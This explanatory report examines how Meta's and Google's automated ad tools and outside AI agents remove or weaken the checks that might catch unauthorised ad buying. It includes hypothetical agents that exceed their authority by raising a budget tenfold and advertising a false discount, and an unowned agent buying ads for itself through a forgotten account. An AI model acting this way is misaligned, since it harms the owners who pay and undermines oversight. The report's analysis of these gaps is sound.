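# Automated ad-buying tools and the checks that could catch an autonomous AI agent

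## What an ad campaign is and who checks it

Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sell advertising space by auction, and a business can buy it without speaking to a salesperson. The buyer opens an account, states a goal and a budget, and supplies text and pictures. The platform's software then decides whose ad each person sees. A campaign is a set of ads with one objective and a budget. A person used to choose most of a campaign's settings, but Meta's Advantage+ and Google's Performance Max now make many of those choices. AI agents have also begun to operate the accounts. An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools.

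Each choice that people made by hand gave them a chance to notice a mistake or an intruder. Whether anyone would now notice an AI agent buying ads that nobody authorised depends on which of those manual checks remain and how well they ever worked.

### A small campaign bought by hand

A candle shop with $50 a day to spend on Facebook and Instagram ads starts with an ad account, which Meta's *Marketing API Reference* says represents "the business entity managing ads". Each person who uses the account holds a role on it, and one person can hold roles on several accounts. A freelancer can work in the shop's account under her own name, while the ads are charged to the shop's card.

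Meta's *Ads and Commerce*, a guide for software developers, describes three levels inside the account. The campaign has an objective, such as online sales, and Meta's system checks that every ad added to the campaign fits that objective. The next level down is the ad set, which holds the budget, schedule, audience and bid for all the ads inside it. The ad holds the creative, which is the text and image or video that people see. Nobody can change a creative once it exists, so using a new photograph means making a new creative.

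Our owner makes one ad set with a budget of $50 a day for two weeks, aimed at adults within thirty miles who like home decoration. She chooses the Instagram feed as the placement, which is the spot where the ad appears.

Next, she chooses how to bid. She can cap what she offers in any one auction, though Meta's *Bid Strategy* warns that a cap takes more time to manage and may leave part of the budget unspent. Or she can set no cap and let Meta look for the most results her $50 will buy, which Meta also calls automatic bidding. So a machine may do the bidding even in a campaign "bought by hand", and this was already true before people talked about AI agents.

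She uploads a photograph, writes a headline, links to her website and submits the ad. Its status changes to "In review" while Meta checks it against the advertising rules. This step is largely automated and, according to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, typically takes 24 hours or less. After that, the ad can enter auctions.

Each time there is a space to fill, the platform runs an auction. According to Instagram, its system first gathers the ads aimed at an audience that includes the viewer. It then gives each ad a "total value score" based on the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, and a measure of ad quality, and it shows the ad with the highest score. A higher bid can therefore lose to a lower one. In a simplified version that ignores quality and multiplies the other two numbers, the candle shop bids $8 for a sale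 and has a 2% chance of making one, so its ad scores 16 cents. A furniture chain bids $12 with a 1% chance, so its ad scores 12 cents and the candle shop's ad is shown. Google's auction is similar but uses six factors, including the quality of the page behind the ad, a minimum quality threshold, and context such as the person's location and device. The advertiser often pays less than its maximum bid.

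None of these factors concerns who placed the ad or whether anybody approved it. The auction can show a poor ad less often, because people who hide it lower its quality score, but it delivers a well-made ad just as readily when nobody has authorised it.

Finally, the owner opens the report, which shows how much she spent, how many people clicked, and how many bought. She pauses the ad that did badly and moves its budget elsewhere.

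### The people on the way

In a shop this small, the owner may be the only person who sees the campaign before its audience does. She is also the only person in the chain who knows whether the business meant to run this ad at all.

Larger advertisers employ a media buyer to set up campaigns and watch the spending, or hire an agency to do it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, holds that an agency must independently check the evidence behind a claim rather than take the client's word for it. The advertiser needs that evidence before the ad runs, which is a reason for a company selling supplements or sunscreen to have a lawyer read the copy first. Because the lawyer is checking the wording, he would probably not notice that the daily budget had tripled.

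Software does most of the platform's ad review. In an older explanation quoted by Social Media Today, Facebook said that its review was largely automated and that its human teams were more heavily involved when an advertiser asked it to reconsider a decision. A Meta employee may never see an ad that is approved without problems.

### Review points and who holds them

A review point is any moment when a person or system could both notice that an ad, account or payment is wrong and stop it. A customer who finds the candle ad suspicious cannot stop it herself, so her report counts as a review point only because it reaches a company that can.

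| Holder | Review points in the candle campaign | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Agreeing the wording and budget; setting up the campaign; reading the daily report; checking the card statement | Pause the ad, cut the budget, take away someone's access |
| Platform | Checks on identity and payment; ad review before launch; repeat review and monitoring of the account while ads run | Reject the ad, restrict the account, ask for proof of identity |
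| Outsiders | A viewer's report; a search of the ad library; a competitor's complaint; an inquiry by a regulator or state attorney general | Alert the platform or the authorities; in some cases obtain a legal order |

The platform has the account's history and handles every ad, but its ad review checks ads against its rules, so an ordinary candle ad can pass even if the shop's owner never ordered it. Outsiders usually check ads only after they have started running. FTC staff cannot clear ads in advance, and the agency concentrates on national campaigns and patterns of deception, which it finds partly through complaints. Anyone can search the ads now running on Meta's services in its public Ad Library, but a stranger who found the candle ad there couldn't tell whether the shop wanted it.

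The advertiser's own review points are therefore the natural place to catch an unauthorised ad with harmless content. They are also the checks that automation affects most directly.

### What automation does to a check

Sometimes automation removes the check altogether. If software picks the audience, nobody looks at the audience setting and notices that it says Brazil. In Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation*, Hayley Owen, a media director at the agency Deutsch, described playing "Whac-A-Mole" to find features that Meta had switched on without telling her team. A Meta spokesperson replied that since March 2026 an advertiser who opts out of the automated creative features keeps that preference for later campaigns. Owen caught changes she hadn't decided on because it was her job to look for them, but the candle shop has no professional doing that job.

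A check can also stay in place while reviewers give each item less attention. Marketing Brew reported that a client of another agency, The Charles Group, asked for 300 creative assets, but the total reached 1,000 once the team had made versions of each concept for different types of customer. One person approving them all in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each. Agencies told the outlet that Meta's newer system for matching ads to people rewards a wide supply of material. The Charles Group's founder, Aaron Edwards, thinks many marketers misread this, and that a handful of distinct ideas works better than many near-copies. The demand for so many assets may be partly a fashion, but someone still has to approve them while it lasts.

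The least visible damage occurs when the signal a check relies on stops distinguishing good from bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intruders control ten of a platform's 10,000 accounts, and that the platform flags any account with edits at four in the morning. Half of the hijacked accounts and 1% of the honest ones show such edits. The platform therefore flags five hijacked accounts and about a hundred honest ones, so roughly one flag in 21 is a real case, and a small team can work through the list. If honest owners then hand their accounts to software that runs all night, until 40% of honest accounts show such edits, the same rule still flags the five hijacked accounts but also flags about 4,000 honest ones. Only about one flag in 800 is now a real case, which makes the check nearly useless even though the rule hasn't changed.

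The media buyer's daily report may already be becoming less useful as a warning. Jeremy Schulkin of the agency Hawke Media told Marketing Brew that he continues to see too much money going to low-quality placements and to regions where few people respond. Unusual spending in an unexpected region was once a fair sign that a person had made a mistake or that someone without permission was in the account. If the platform's own tools routinely produce the same pattern, a buyer has less reason to call and ask about it.

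Automation can also move a check earlier instead of removing it. Someone who no longer approves each ad can still decide in advance which websites are off limits and how much the campaign may spend in a day. This has a drawback when the advertiser's legal responsibilities stay the same. In Performance Max, Google's software can write headlines from the advertiser's website, but the advertiser is still responsible for reviewing them, according to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*. Automation can also strengthen a check by applying it more often than human staff probably could. Every new or edited ad goes into review automatically, and a change to the ad starts the review again, according to Google's *About the ad review process*.

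### Whose software, and whose instructions

Automated ad buying can mean two different things. In the first, the advertiser sets up a campaign with a goal and a budget, and the platform's own software, such as Meta's or Google's, determines how to spend the budget.

In the other, an AI agent from outside the platform operates the account in the advertiser's place. It needs write access, or permission to create or change campaigns, not just read reports. It may get this through the Marketing API, Meta's interface for other companies' software, or through an MCP server, a newer kind of service that presents a platform's functions to agents as tools. According to Meta's *Bidding*, the auction works the same way for ads that come through the API as for ads from Meta's own tools.

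Both kinds of agent are growing at the same time. In October 2026, Meio & Mensagem's *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026), from the Brazilian trade press, reported that Meta's advertisers could now create a campaign by conversation. Engage's *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (2026), from Italy, covered Meta's new agents inside Ads Manager, the control panel where advertisers work, and wider links to outside AI tools. The word "agent" can therefore refer to either kind, so a checker needs to know who runs the software and who can see its instructions. A platform can inspect what its own agent did and what the user asked of it, but it may see only the resulting commands from an outside agent.

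Those instructions separate the three kinds of agent that a check might have to deal with. None of the following examples is a reported case.

- An authorised agent does what the account's owner asked. The candle shop's owner tells it to pause any ad that has sold nothing in a week, and it pauses two.
- An agent exceeding its authority has legitimate access and does something the owner did not ask for or would forbid. Told to raise sales before Christmas, it lifts the budget from $50 a day to $500 and advertises a discount that the shop does not offer.
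- An agent without an accountable owner buys ads for itself, through an account that no responsible person knowingly gave it. It might run ads for a service of its own from an account that the shop opened years ago and forgot.

The three can look much alike to the platform, with a real account, a working card and a tidy set of ads. The agent that pauses two ads and the agent that multiplies the budget by ten may even be the same software using the same login on different days. The difference is what the owner wanted, and the platform has no record of that unless somebody provides one.

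### Would the missing people have noticed?

People who worry about automation first point out that fewer and fewer people are involved. Marketing Brew summarised Mark Zuckerberg's vision as a business one day entering a credit card number and a goal, and AI doing the rest. The owner in the candle campaign would then review only the payment and perhaps glance at the results. Advertisers could drop their agencies too. Digiday's *Meta courts agencies with expanded ad tools while AI reshapes the industry* described agencies as "on alert" because automated tools make it easier for advertisers to manage without them, although Nicola Mendelsohn, who heads Meta's global business group, called them "our critical partners". A shop that drops its agency also loses the independent check on its claims that US law expects an agency to make. Schulkin, whose agency puts 60 to 70% of its Meta spending through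 Advantage+, still finds badly set-up ads and expects campaigns to need people "for quite some time". He sells the services of such people, which is a reason to doubt his forecast but less of a reason to doubt the faults he reports.

The opposing view is that these people were never the effective barrier. Meta's review was already largely automated, no regulator approved ads in advance, and most small advertisers had little oversight to lose. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reported that Zuckerberg told investors nine million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI creative tools. Presumably few of them ever had a media buyer, let alone a lawyer reading the copy. The argument is stronger for fraud, because a swindler who buys ads is himself the advertiser and controls every check on the advertiser's side. On this view, whatever has kept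 bad ads out must be the platform, the payment system and the people who complain, and automation leaves those in place or improves them.

A count of the bad ads that each group used to stop would do much to settle this, but it would be hard to assemble because an ad that a media buyer deletes before launch leaves no public trace. The swindler argument applies well to an agent without an accountable owner, since nobody honest is on the advertiser's side. It is much weaker for an agent exceeding its authority, because the owner is honest, knows what she asked for, and could stop the agent in a minute if anything led her to look.

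## Setting up a campaign with Advantage+ or Performance Max

An owner who chooses fewer settings herself has less to compare a suspicious campaign with. Advantage+ and Performance Max both reduce her choices. Meta's Advantage+ keeps the old structure of campaign, ad set and ad, but the software now fills in most of the settings. Google's Performance Max is a campaign type that contains no ads in the traditional sense.

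### The settings behind Advantage+

*Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) traces Meta's tools to a change Apple made to the iPhone's software in April 2021. Meta lost most of the identifiers it had used to follow a person from an ad to a purchase. It could still estimate which ads led to purchases, but only with more data than any single advertiser had. Meta introduced the Advantage name in March 2022 and a largely automated campaign type for online shops that August.

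Advertisers then had to choose between the automated type and a manual campaign. On 29 May 2025 Meta began merging the two into a single setup, as Mahon (2025), in *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales and App*, told developers. Meta's system now works out whether a campaign counts as Advantage+ from three settings, or "levers", according to Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*:

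- Budget: the advertiser sets one budget for the whole campaign, and Meta's software divides it among the ad sets. The advertiser may still cap the cost of a result or demand a minimum return, although Meta recommends no cap.
- Audience: at least one ad set leaves Meta free to look beyond the people the advertiser described.
- Placements: every ad set leaves all placements open. The advertiser can exclude a placement for the whole ad account without affecting the status.

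A campaign for sales, app installs or leads shows as "Advantage+ on" if it meets all of these conditions, and the whole campaign loses that status if any one fails. Suppose the candle shop's owner excludes Messenger from one ad set. The campaign now counts as off, but Meta's software still divides the budget and widens the audience, so "off" doesn't mean that a person is running the campaign.

An "on" status is equally weak evidence that a person chose automation. Even if a developer explicitly switches Advantage+ audience off, the audience lever still counts as on if one ad set has default age and gender settings and isn't limited to a particular customer list. The status only describes how open the settings are. Any software with permission to read the campaign can look it up, and it may be more useful to a checker as a sign of change, because a switch between on and off usually means that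 someone altered a lever or accepted a prompt to do so.

### Suggestions and hard limits

An advertiser can now specify its audience in three ways, according to Jon Loomer Digital's *A Guide to Meta Ads Targeting in 2026*. Controls are firm limits that apply even with the automation on. Suggestions are hints that Meta may ignore. Restrictions are also firm limits, but the advertiser can set them only by switching the automation off.

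The controls are location, minimum age, language and lists of people to exclude. According to Meta's *Advantage+ audience*, the minimum age can be anything from 18 to 25, while Meta fixes the maximum at 65. A wine merchant in the United States can therefore exclude people under 21, but a shop that wants to exclude people over 50 has to turn the automation off. The location control covers people who were recently in an area as well as residents, so the candle shop's ads can also reach tourists within its thirty-mile limit.

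Age range, gender, interests and lists of people to include are suggestions by default. The owner can turn age and gender back into firm limits, but for most campaign goals she can't do this with interests. Meta's *Advantage Targeting* lists 21 goals for which Meta always looks beyond the interests an advertiser names. These goals include app installs, landing page visits and conversions outside Meta's services, such as a purchase on the shop's own website. So the choice of people who like home decoration was also only a suggestion for the owner who bought her campaign by hand.

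Outsiders can't easily tell how much a suggestion counts. Jon Loomer Digital reports that Meta's documentation once described suggestions as "prioritized" and that the word has since disappeared. The guide also describes campaigns that asked people to fill in a contact form, in which Meta spent a high share of the author's budget on people aged 65 and over. Meta's software was optimizing for more forms, and this group filled them in at a low cost, but they were poor prospects. The author caught the problem because he knew his customers, and nothing in the settings would have shown it. This is one practitioner's experience, not a measured rate.

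Setting up an unauthorised campaign used to require choosing an audience, and an odd choice, such as gambling interests in a candle shop's account, could reveal it. Meta now advises developers who want the full effect of the automation to set no targeting besides location, or else to opt in to Advantage+ audience. A blank audience therefore gives reviewers little reason for suspicion, though they can still check the location.

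### How Meta picks from millions of ads

Meta uses the same chain of models to match ads to people in both manual and automated campaigns. When an ad space becomes available, Andromeda first narrows tens of millions of possible ads to a few thousand (Meta, 2024). Larger ranking models then make the predictions that the auction uses to choose among those ads.

The Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, improves those later predictions. It learns from the content of ads and from how people respond to both ads and ordinary posts, including long histories of clicks and views. According to Meta (2025), GEM then passes what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve particular parts of Facebook and Instagram and must respond quickly. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reported that GEM had trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained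 on several thousand processors.

Open settings leave more of the choice to these models. Meta said that Advantage+ makes more ads eligible for each space because fewer advertisers rule people out in advance. If a client asked why an ad had reached retired people in Ohio, a media buyer could once point to the setting that allowed it, but now the reason may be that a model predicted that those people would buy.

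### What Performance Max takes over

A single Performance Max campaign can buy space on Google Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps, Discover and the other websites in Google's Display network. The advertiser supplies a conversion goal, a budget and some material. (A conversion is whatever action the advertiser wants, usually a sale.)

A Performance Max campaign contains no ad groups or ads, according to PPC Land, a trade news site, so a developer who asks Google's interface for a list of its ads gets no rows back. A tool that an agency built to list every ad for a person to approve would show nothing for these campaigns until somebody rewrote it.

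The advertiser supplies asset groups instead of finished ads. Each group is a themed set of headlines, descriptions, images, videos and web addresses, which Google's software uses to assemble an ad for each space. The candle shop might have one group for beeswax candles and another for Christmas gifts. Search Engine Journal's *Google Performance Max* lists the limits for a group as 15 headlines, five descriptions and 20 images. An ad with one of each could take 1,500 forms, so a person can approve the parts but can't realistically approve every finished ad. Google can also generate material that the advertiser left out, such as a video.

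The owner can describe her likely customers, for instance by uploading a list of past buyers. Google calls this an audience signal, and the software uses it as a starting point without limiting who sees the ads. She can also give hints about what customers might search for, called search themes. Each asset group can have up to 50 of these phrases, such as "handmade candle gift", and Google gives them the same priority as loosely matched keywords. If she also runs an ordinary Search campaign with that exact phrase as a keyword, Google normally shows the ad from the Search campaign. Google warns, though, that it may occasionally show the Performance Max ad instead if the Search campaign is short of budget.

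When Google's Final URL expansion feature is on, Google may send a person who searched for beeswax candles to the beeswax page on the owner's website instead of the page she entered, and may write a headline to match. The owner therefore can't treat an address she never typed as a clear sign that something is wrong with the ad. She has to know every page on her website to spot one that doesn't belong. She can switch the feature off.

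Advertisers had few ways to steer Performance Max when it launched in 2021. Google later added exclusions, many of them in response to complaints, and advertisers can now block searches, brand names, age groups and device types. In March 2025 Google raised the limit on blocked search terms to 10,000 per account, and during that year it extended blocking to individual campaigns. By July 2026 some accounts could also turn off Display and the outside search sites that carry Google's ads. Rijo reports that on 21 January 2025 Meta, by contrast, removed the option to exclude people by their interests, citing 22% better performance without it.

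Exclusions limit damage that the advertiser can foresee. The candle shop's owner can keep her ads off searches for candlestick charts, but she will probably think of this only after stock traders have clicked on them.

### One bid, worked through

Google's software makes a separate bid in every auction. Performance Max supports two bidding strategies. One aims for the most conversions, with an optional target cost per conversion. The other aims for the highest total conversion value, with an optional target return on ad spend, which is the value of the sales divided by the cost of the ads.

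Suppose the candle shop sells a $100 gift box and sets a target return of 4, so it wants $4 in sales for every $1 it spends. Someone searches for a candle gift, and the software estimates a 2% chance that a click will lead to a sale.

- Expected value of a click: 2% × $100 = $2.00
- Most the shop can pay for it: $2.00 ÷ 4 = $0.50

A hundred such clicks would cost $50 and bring two sales worth a total of $200, which is the return the owner asked for. A target cost of $25 per sale leads to the same bid, because 2% of $25 is also 50 cents. For a person with only a 0.5% chance of buying, the bid falls to 12.5 cents.

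In practice, the software also has to keep to the budget. If the owner sets no target, there is no fixed ceiling of 50 cents, and the software looks for the best results within the budget. The owner can also have it bid more for new customers than for existing ones. Search Engine Journal found this option selected by default during setup in 2025, although it works only with the value strategy and a list of at least 1,000 people that helps identify existing customers. If the shop values a new customer at an extra $20, the bid in the example rises to 60 cents.

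The owner chose only the target return of 4 in this calculation. The software estimates the chance of a sale, and the $100 comes from her website's reports. If the true chance is 1%, the hundred clicks bring one sale and the return is 2. If a faulty setting counts every visit to the checkout page as a completed sale, the software will bid for people who abandon their baskets, and the reported return will look high. A person setting bids by hand could make the same mistake, but she might become suspicious when the reported sales exceeded the number of candles leaving the shop.

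Google can also change how the calculation works. PPC Land reports that on 17 August 2026 Google began rolling out a change for campaigns that have a target and are limited by their budget. Some had been buying conversions for less than the target, and Google now pushes them towards it. A shop with a target of $25 might see its cost per sale rise from $18 to nearly $25 without anyone touching the account. A checker who saw only the rise could easily mistake it for interference.

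### Who lost which decision

The last column of this table is a judgement about what an attentive person could have seen, and not a measured rate of detection.

| Decision | Who made it in a manual campaign | Who makes it now | Could the person who lost it have noticed a bad campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Advertiser | Advertiser | Not lost; a strange goal still shows in the settings |
| Total budget | Advertiser | Advertiser, with suggested amounts from Google | Not lost; a tenfold rise still shows |
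| Country or area | Advertiser | Advertiser | Not lost |
| Division of the budget | Media buyer | Meta's software among ad sets; Google's among channels | Yes, if money moved to a product or channel she had not planned |
| Bid in each auction | Media buyer, or already the platform's software | Platform's software, within any target or cap | Rarely, because nobody watched single auctions |
| Age, gender and interests | Media buyer, partly as suggestions | Platform's software, starting from suggestions | Yes, if the audience did not fit the product |
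| Placement | Media buyer | Platform's software, apart from exclusions | Sometimes; an odd placement suggests an error more often than an intruder |
| Searches that trigger the ad | Media buyer, through keywords | Google's software, starting from search themes | Yes; keywords for something the shop does not sell are hard to miss |
| Page behind the ad | Advertiser | Google's software, if URL expansion is on | Yes, and this was among the best clues |
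| Combination of headline and picture | Advertiser or media buyer | Platform's software | Yes, by reading the finished ad |

The advertiser still sets the total budget. If the agent raises the candle shop's spending from $50 a day to $500, an owner who checks can see the change in either tool. However, Google suggests up to three daily budgets, called low, medium and high, and says that a higher one may make the campaign more effective, so the increase may look like an accepted recommendation.

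Advantage+ and Performance Max have made it harder to spot a campaign for something the shop doesn't sell. Someone setting up that campaign by hand had to choose keywords, an audience and placements, and a media buyer could have found any of those choices strange. The automated tools can run the same campaign with just a goal, a budget, a location and some pictures.

### Defaults and forced moves

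Many advertisers handed over these decisions without deliberately choosing to. Patel (2025), in *Upcoming ASC and AAC MAPI deprecation, Migration Options to Advantage+*, described an "automation-first setup" as the new default for app, sales and leads campaigns. When a developer creates an ad set with an open audience and omits the audience setting, Meta turns on Advantage+ audience. If the audience is narrow, Meta's system returns an error until the developer chooses on or off.

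Meta has applied the same rule to ads for housing, jobs and financial services since 29 July 2026 (Farah and Jain, 2026, *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0*). The error forces a decision, which is unusual among these defaults, but an AI agent creating the ad set can supply the missing value as easily as a person can.

Other changes in the same release took effect without any decision by advertisers. Campaigns that use the Status section of WhatsApp now reach people whose age Meta doesn't know, unless the advertiser changes that setting. Meta also removed Instagram's Explore feed as a placement and automatically moved the spending to other eligible placements.

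Meta also began phasing out the older campaign types. From October 2025 the newest version of its developer interface no longer accepted the original Advantage+ shopping and app campaigns, though older versions still did. Meta released version 25.0 of the interface on 18 February 2026, and its *Version 25.0* (2026) says that from 19 May no version would allow anyone to create, copy or update these campaigns. *ASC and AAC deprecation MAPI V25.0* (Patel, 2026) made a temporary exception for campaigns that cap spending on existing customers, a feature that Advantage+ no longer has. Patel wrote that Meta would pause all remaining old campaigns with version 26.0, which he expected in September. That version came out in July, and Farah and Jain's announcement of it doesn't mention the pause.

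These moves can cause false alarms for anyone watching an account for intruders. When an advertiser copies an old campaign with a customer cap into the new structure, the copy gets a new identification number. Meta offered some large partners the option of having all such campaigns in an account copied on an agreed date. Migration also returns a campaign to its learning stage, when the software is still gathering data on who responds. A legitimate account could therefore suddenly contain a batch of new campaigns with no history, which is roughly what an intruder would leave behind. A team that switched off a warning rule because of these false alarms may not have switched it back on.

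Google had forced a similar move earlier, in 2022. Between July and September it automatically converted Smart Shopping campaigns to Performance Max, and in August it began converting Local campaigns. Advertisers could not create either of the older types afterwards.

Complaints about being opted in, such as Owen's at Deutsch, are about pressure as well as surprise. Owen told Marketing Brew that she felt pushed to try some of the lower-risk suggestions so that her clients' campaigns wouldn't "get dinged". Meta's spokesperson, Alisha Swinteck, replied that Meta does not penalise advertisers for opting out and that using Advantage+ is not a factor in how it delivers ads. She also said that a campaign with enough manual controls may switch to "Advantage+ off", and that the system may then prompt the advertiser to turn automation back on. Both accounts can be true, because an advertiser who is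 free to refuse can still see the prompt often enough to give in.

The trade press has two accounts of what may be the same feature. Rijo describes a default from 16 October 2025 involving up to 5% of an advertiser's budget. MediaPost's *Meta API Update Finds Alt Uses For Excluded Ad Placements* reports that advertisers can let Meta spend up to 5% on placements they have excluded, and that developers have to ask for this explicitly. If so, Meta may have switched the feature on in one tool and left it off in another. Five per cent of the candle shop's budget is only $2.50 a day, but where the feature is on, an ad in an excluded placement no longer proves that someone changed the settings.

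### Adoption and measured performance

More than a million advertisers were using Performance Max by April 2025, according to Tal Akabas, a director of product management at Google Ads. Schulkin's figure for Advantage+, 60 to 70% of Meta spending, covers only his own agency, and he told Marketing Brew that many brands were still testing Advantage+. Advantage+ campaigns are also hard to count, because a campaign can lose the label over a single placement and still run mostly on automatic settings.

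When Meta launched the original shopping campaigns in August 2022, it reported results from 15 A/B tests, which compare two versions by showing them to separate groups of people. Advertisers spent 12% less on ads per purchase with the automated campaigns than with their usual ones. That figure is an average, so some advertisers may have done worse, and it depends on how good their usual campaigns were. Meta has since replaced both the campaign type and much of the system behind it, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

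Meta's later claims are less detailed. In 2024 Meta reported a 22% higher return on ad spend among advertisers who switched on AI features they hadn't used before, but it didn't describe a comparison group. Advertisers choose when to switch these features on. If many did so shortly before Christmas, or while also introducing better photographs, the 22% would include the effects of those changes.

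Meta credited GEM with 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more in the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) credited a wider set of model improvements with cumulative gains of 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. The figures may overlap, so they can't be added. They also reflect improvements to ad ranking in general, which apply to manually bought campaigns too, so they don't show that Advantage+ beats manual buying.

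Outside evidence on Performance Max is more mixed, and much of it comes from companies with something to sell. PPC Land summarises experiments by Haus, a firm that measures incrementality, meaning the sales that would not have happened without the ads. When advertisers excluded searches for their own brand names, the cost of gaining a customer fell in every experiment, by 40% on average.

Invented numbers can illustrate why this might happen. Suppose the candle shop spends $1,000 and the campaign reports 50 sales, or $20 for each. If 30 of those buyers had searched for the shop by name and would have bought anyway, the ads produced only 20 sales, at $50 each. Excluding the shop's name would shift spending towards people who hadn't already decided to buy. But when Haus looked at incremental revenue instead, the result was reversed half the time. The experiments therefore support testing the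 exclusion more strongly than applying it everywhere.

In research published in June 2025, a second company, Intelligency Group, found that the return on ad spend for Google's search ads was 37% lower on outside search sites than on Google Search itself. For most of the time Performance Max has existed, advertisers could not opt out of those sites. The finding suggests that some of the ad space the software could buy was of lower quality, but the research didn't compare automated campaigns with manual ones.

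Google responds to complaints about weak channels by saying that average costs are misleading, because its software looks for the cheapest next sale. Suppose sales have cost the candle shop an average of $40 each on YouTube and $20 on Search. If nearly everyone searching for candles has already seen the shop's ad, the next sale might cost $45 on Search but $30 on YouTube. The software would then be right to put the next dollar into YouTube, even though the averages would lead the owner to move money to Search.

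PPC Land calls this position internally consistent but impossible to test from inside an advertiser's account. The owner can see the $40 and $20 averages, but not the $45 and the $30. When a channel uses up money and brings in few sales, she can't tell from the averages whether the software made a mistake or found the cheapest sale still available.

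## Generating the ads, and the plan to automate the whole campaign

When the candle shop's owner set up her campaign by hand, she took the photograph and wrote the headline herself, so she would have known from an unfamiliar picture that someone else had used the account. Meta's and Google's software can now make text, pictures and video for her, so an unfamiliar ad may come from a stranger or from the platform.

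### From a product page to an ad

Performance Max builds ads from separate parts, some of them made by Google's software, whereas Meta's tools more often start from an existing ad. In Meta's Text Generation feature, the owner types a sentence about her candles and a language model offers reworded versions, which may stress a selling point or add a new message. In June 2026, Meta was extending this to the text inside images, according to PPC Land (2026).

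One Meta feature uses an advertiser's photos to "create full image variations", according to a Meta description quoted by the cycling site Singletracks. Another makes several versions of an image for different types of customer, according to Marketing Dive.

Video used to be the hardest part of making ads for a small shop, which needed a camera and somebody who could edit. In October 2026 Meta launched a tool that turns still images into video ads, Meio & Mensagem reported. Marketers can also vary a video's sound, length, captions or closing scene, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026). The Keyword reported a test in which artificial presenters imitate individual creators' product videos. Meta's software also translates voiceovers, but an owner who knows only English can't check the claims in a Polish version. PPC Land listed eleven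 languages that Meta was adding in June, including Polish and Turkish.

Meta's delivery system then shows several versions and favours the ones that people respond to. A tool that Meta presented in June 2026 shows which ads did well and why, helps generate new ones from that analysis, and tests those too. Its "brand memory" learns a company's identity and tone from the ads already in the account, presumably including any unauthorised ads that somebody had slipped in.

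### Training a model on clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Meta's researchers trained one of the text models. It compares two models built on the same version of Meta's Llama 2. The older one learned to imitate ads rewritten by either a larger language model or contractors. The newer one, AdLlama, had extra training in which clicks served as the reward.

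Meta already had records of ads in which advertisers had tried different texts with the same picture and audience. For each pair of texts, the researchers marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) as the winner. They then trained a separate "reward model" to score any text, so that a larger gap between two scores meant a more confident prediction that the higher-scoring text would win. Under the standard formula, texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance.

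AdLlama then wrote ad texts, received scores for them, and gradually changed to raise this total:

reward score − β × (drift from the starting model) − α × (length of the text)

The researchers chose β and α, the weights on the two penalties. The first penalty discourages texts very unlike those the model would have written before this training. The researchers added the second because the model tended to write too much.

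From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned one of the two models to each of 34,849 advertisers in the United States, who created about 640,000 versions of ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The candle shop would get two more clicks for every thousand views. The estimate is imprecise, because the standard error in the paper implies a 95% range from less than 1% to about 13%.

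Both groups had an AI model, so the experiment can't show that generated text beats human writing. It doesn't show an increase in sales either. The researchers trained on clicks because purchases are much rarer and so give a noisier signal. They are all current or former Meta employees, but random assignment makes the experiment stronger evidence than most of Meta's claims about its ad tools.

For a checker, the choice of reward matters more than the 6.7%. The total above doesn't depend on whether the text is true. "20% off this week" might win more clicks than "hand-poured beeswax" even if the shop has no sale on. Jiang and colleagues mention that future training would need to address following an advertiser's instructions. In their experiment, a person could still catch a false ad because the advertiser had to select each generated version before it could run.

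### Where the advertiser can refuse

The clearest approval point in Meta's tools comes when the owner chooses the ad's text. She can accept a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and can run up to five versions of the text with one ad, including her own. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 versions over the ten weeks, compared with 16.8 in the other group. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. Reviewing about three more short texts in ten weeks would probably take little extra attention.

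Other tools alter an ad without asking about each change. If such a tool is on by default, an owner who doesn't want the changes has to turn it off in the settings beforehand. Meta now saves that choice for later campaigns, but owners still have to know the setting exists.

Some ads may have no finished version to approve. PPC Land reported that in summer 2026 Meta was changing its sales campaigns so that software would assemble an ad for each viewer from a product's title, price, availability and description. The owner can check that her catalogue gives the right price for a beeswax candle, but she can't see the ad in advance because the software makes it just before someone sees it.

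In June 2026 Meta was also testing an approval workflow that lets a team comment on changes to an ad and agree on them inside Meta's tool. An agency could use this to have a second person check an ad before the public sees it, but the candle shop has no second person to do this. Meta warns in its terms that the output of its AI tools may be inaccurate or misleading, and it makes the advertiser responsible for checking that output before publication, according to *Une enseigne de sport critiquée pour une pub IA sur Instagram* on the French technology site Clubic.

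### Ads the advertiser had not seen

In 2026, the American outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram ad showing a bicycle with a second set of handlebars behind the saddle and no visible cranks for the pedals. According to PPC Land (2026), REI said that Meta had automatically enrolled it in an AI personalisation tool, which had altered a supplier's photograph. TechSpot reported that Van Rysel, the bicycle brand, confirmed that the original came from its photo shoot but said it had not made the later images. Meta declined to comment, so the explanation rests on REI's account alone, although Clubic says other advertisers have complained of the same kind of enrolment.

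The ad stayed up for about a week, by most accounts, though Clubic also dates it from late May to 22 June, which would be longer. Reddit users publicly questioned it, as did Amity Rockwell, the professional cyclist in the photograph, who recognised her face. REI took the ad down after the complaints. Strangers could catch this mistake because it was visible in the picture. If the software's only error had been to give the bicycle a colour that Van Rysel doesn't make, few of them would have had reason to object.

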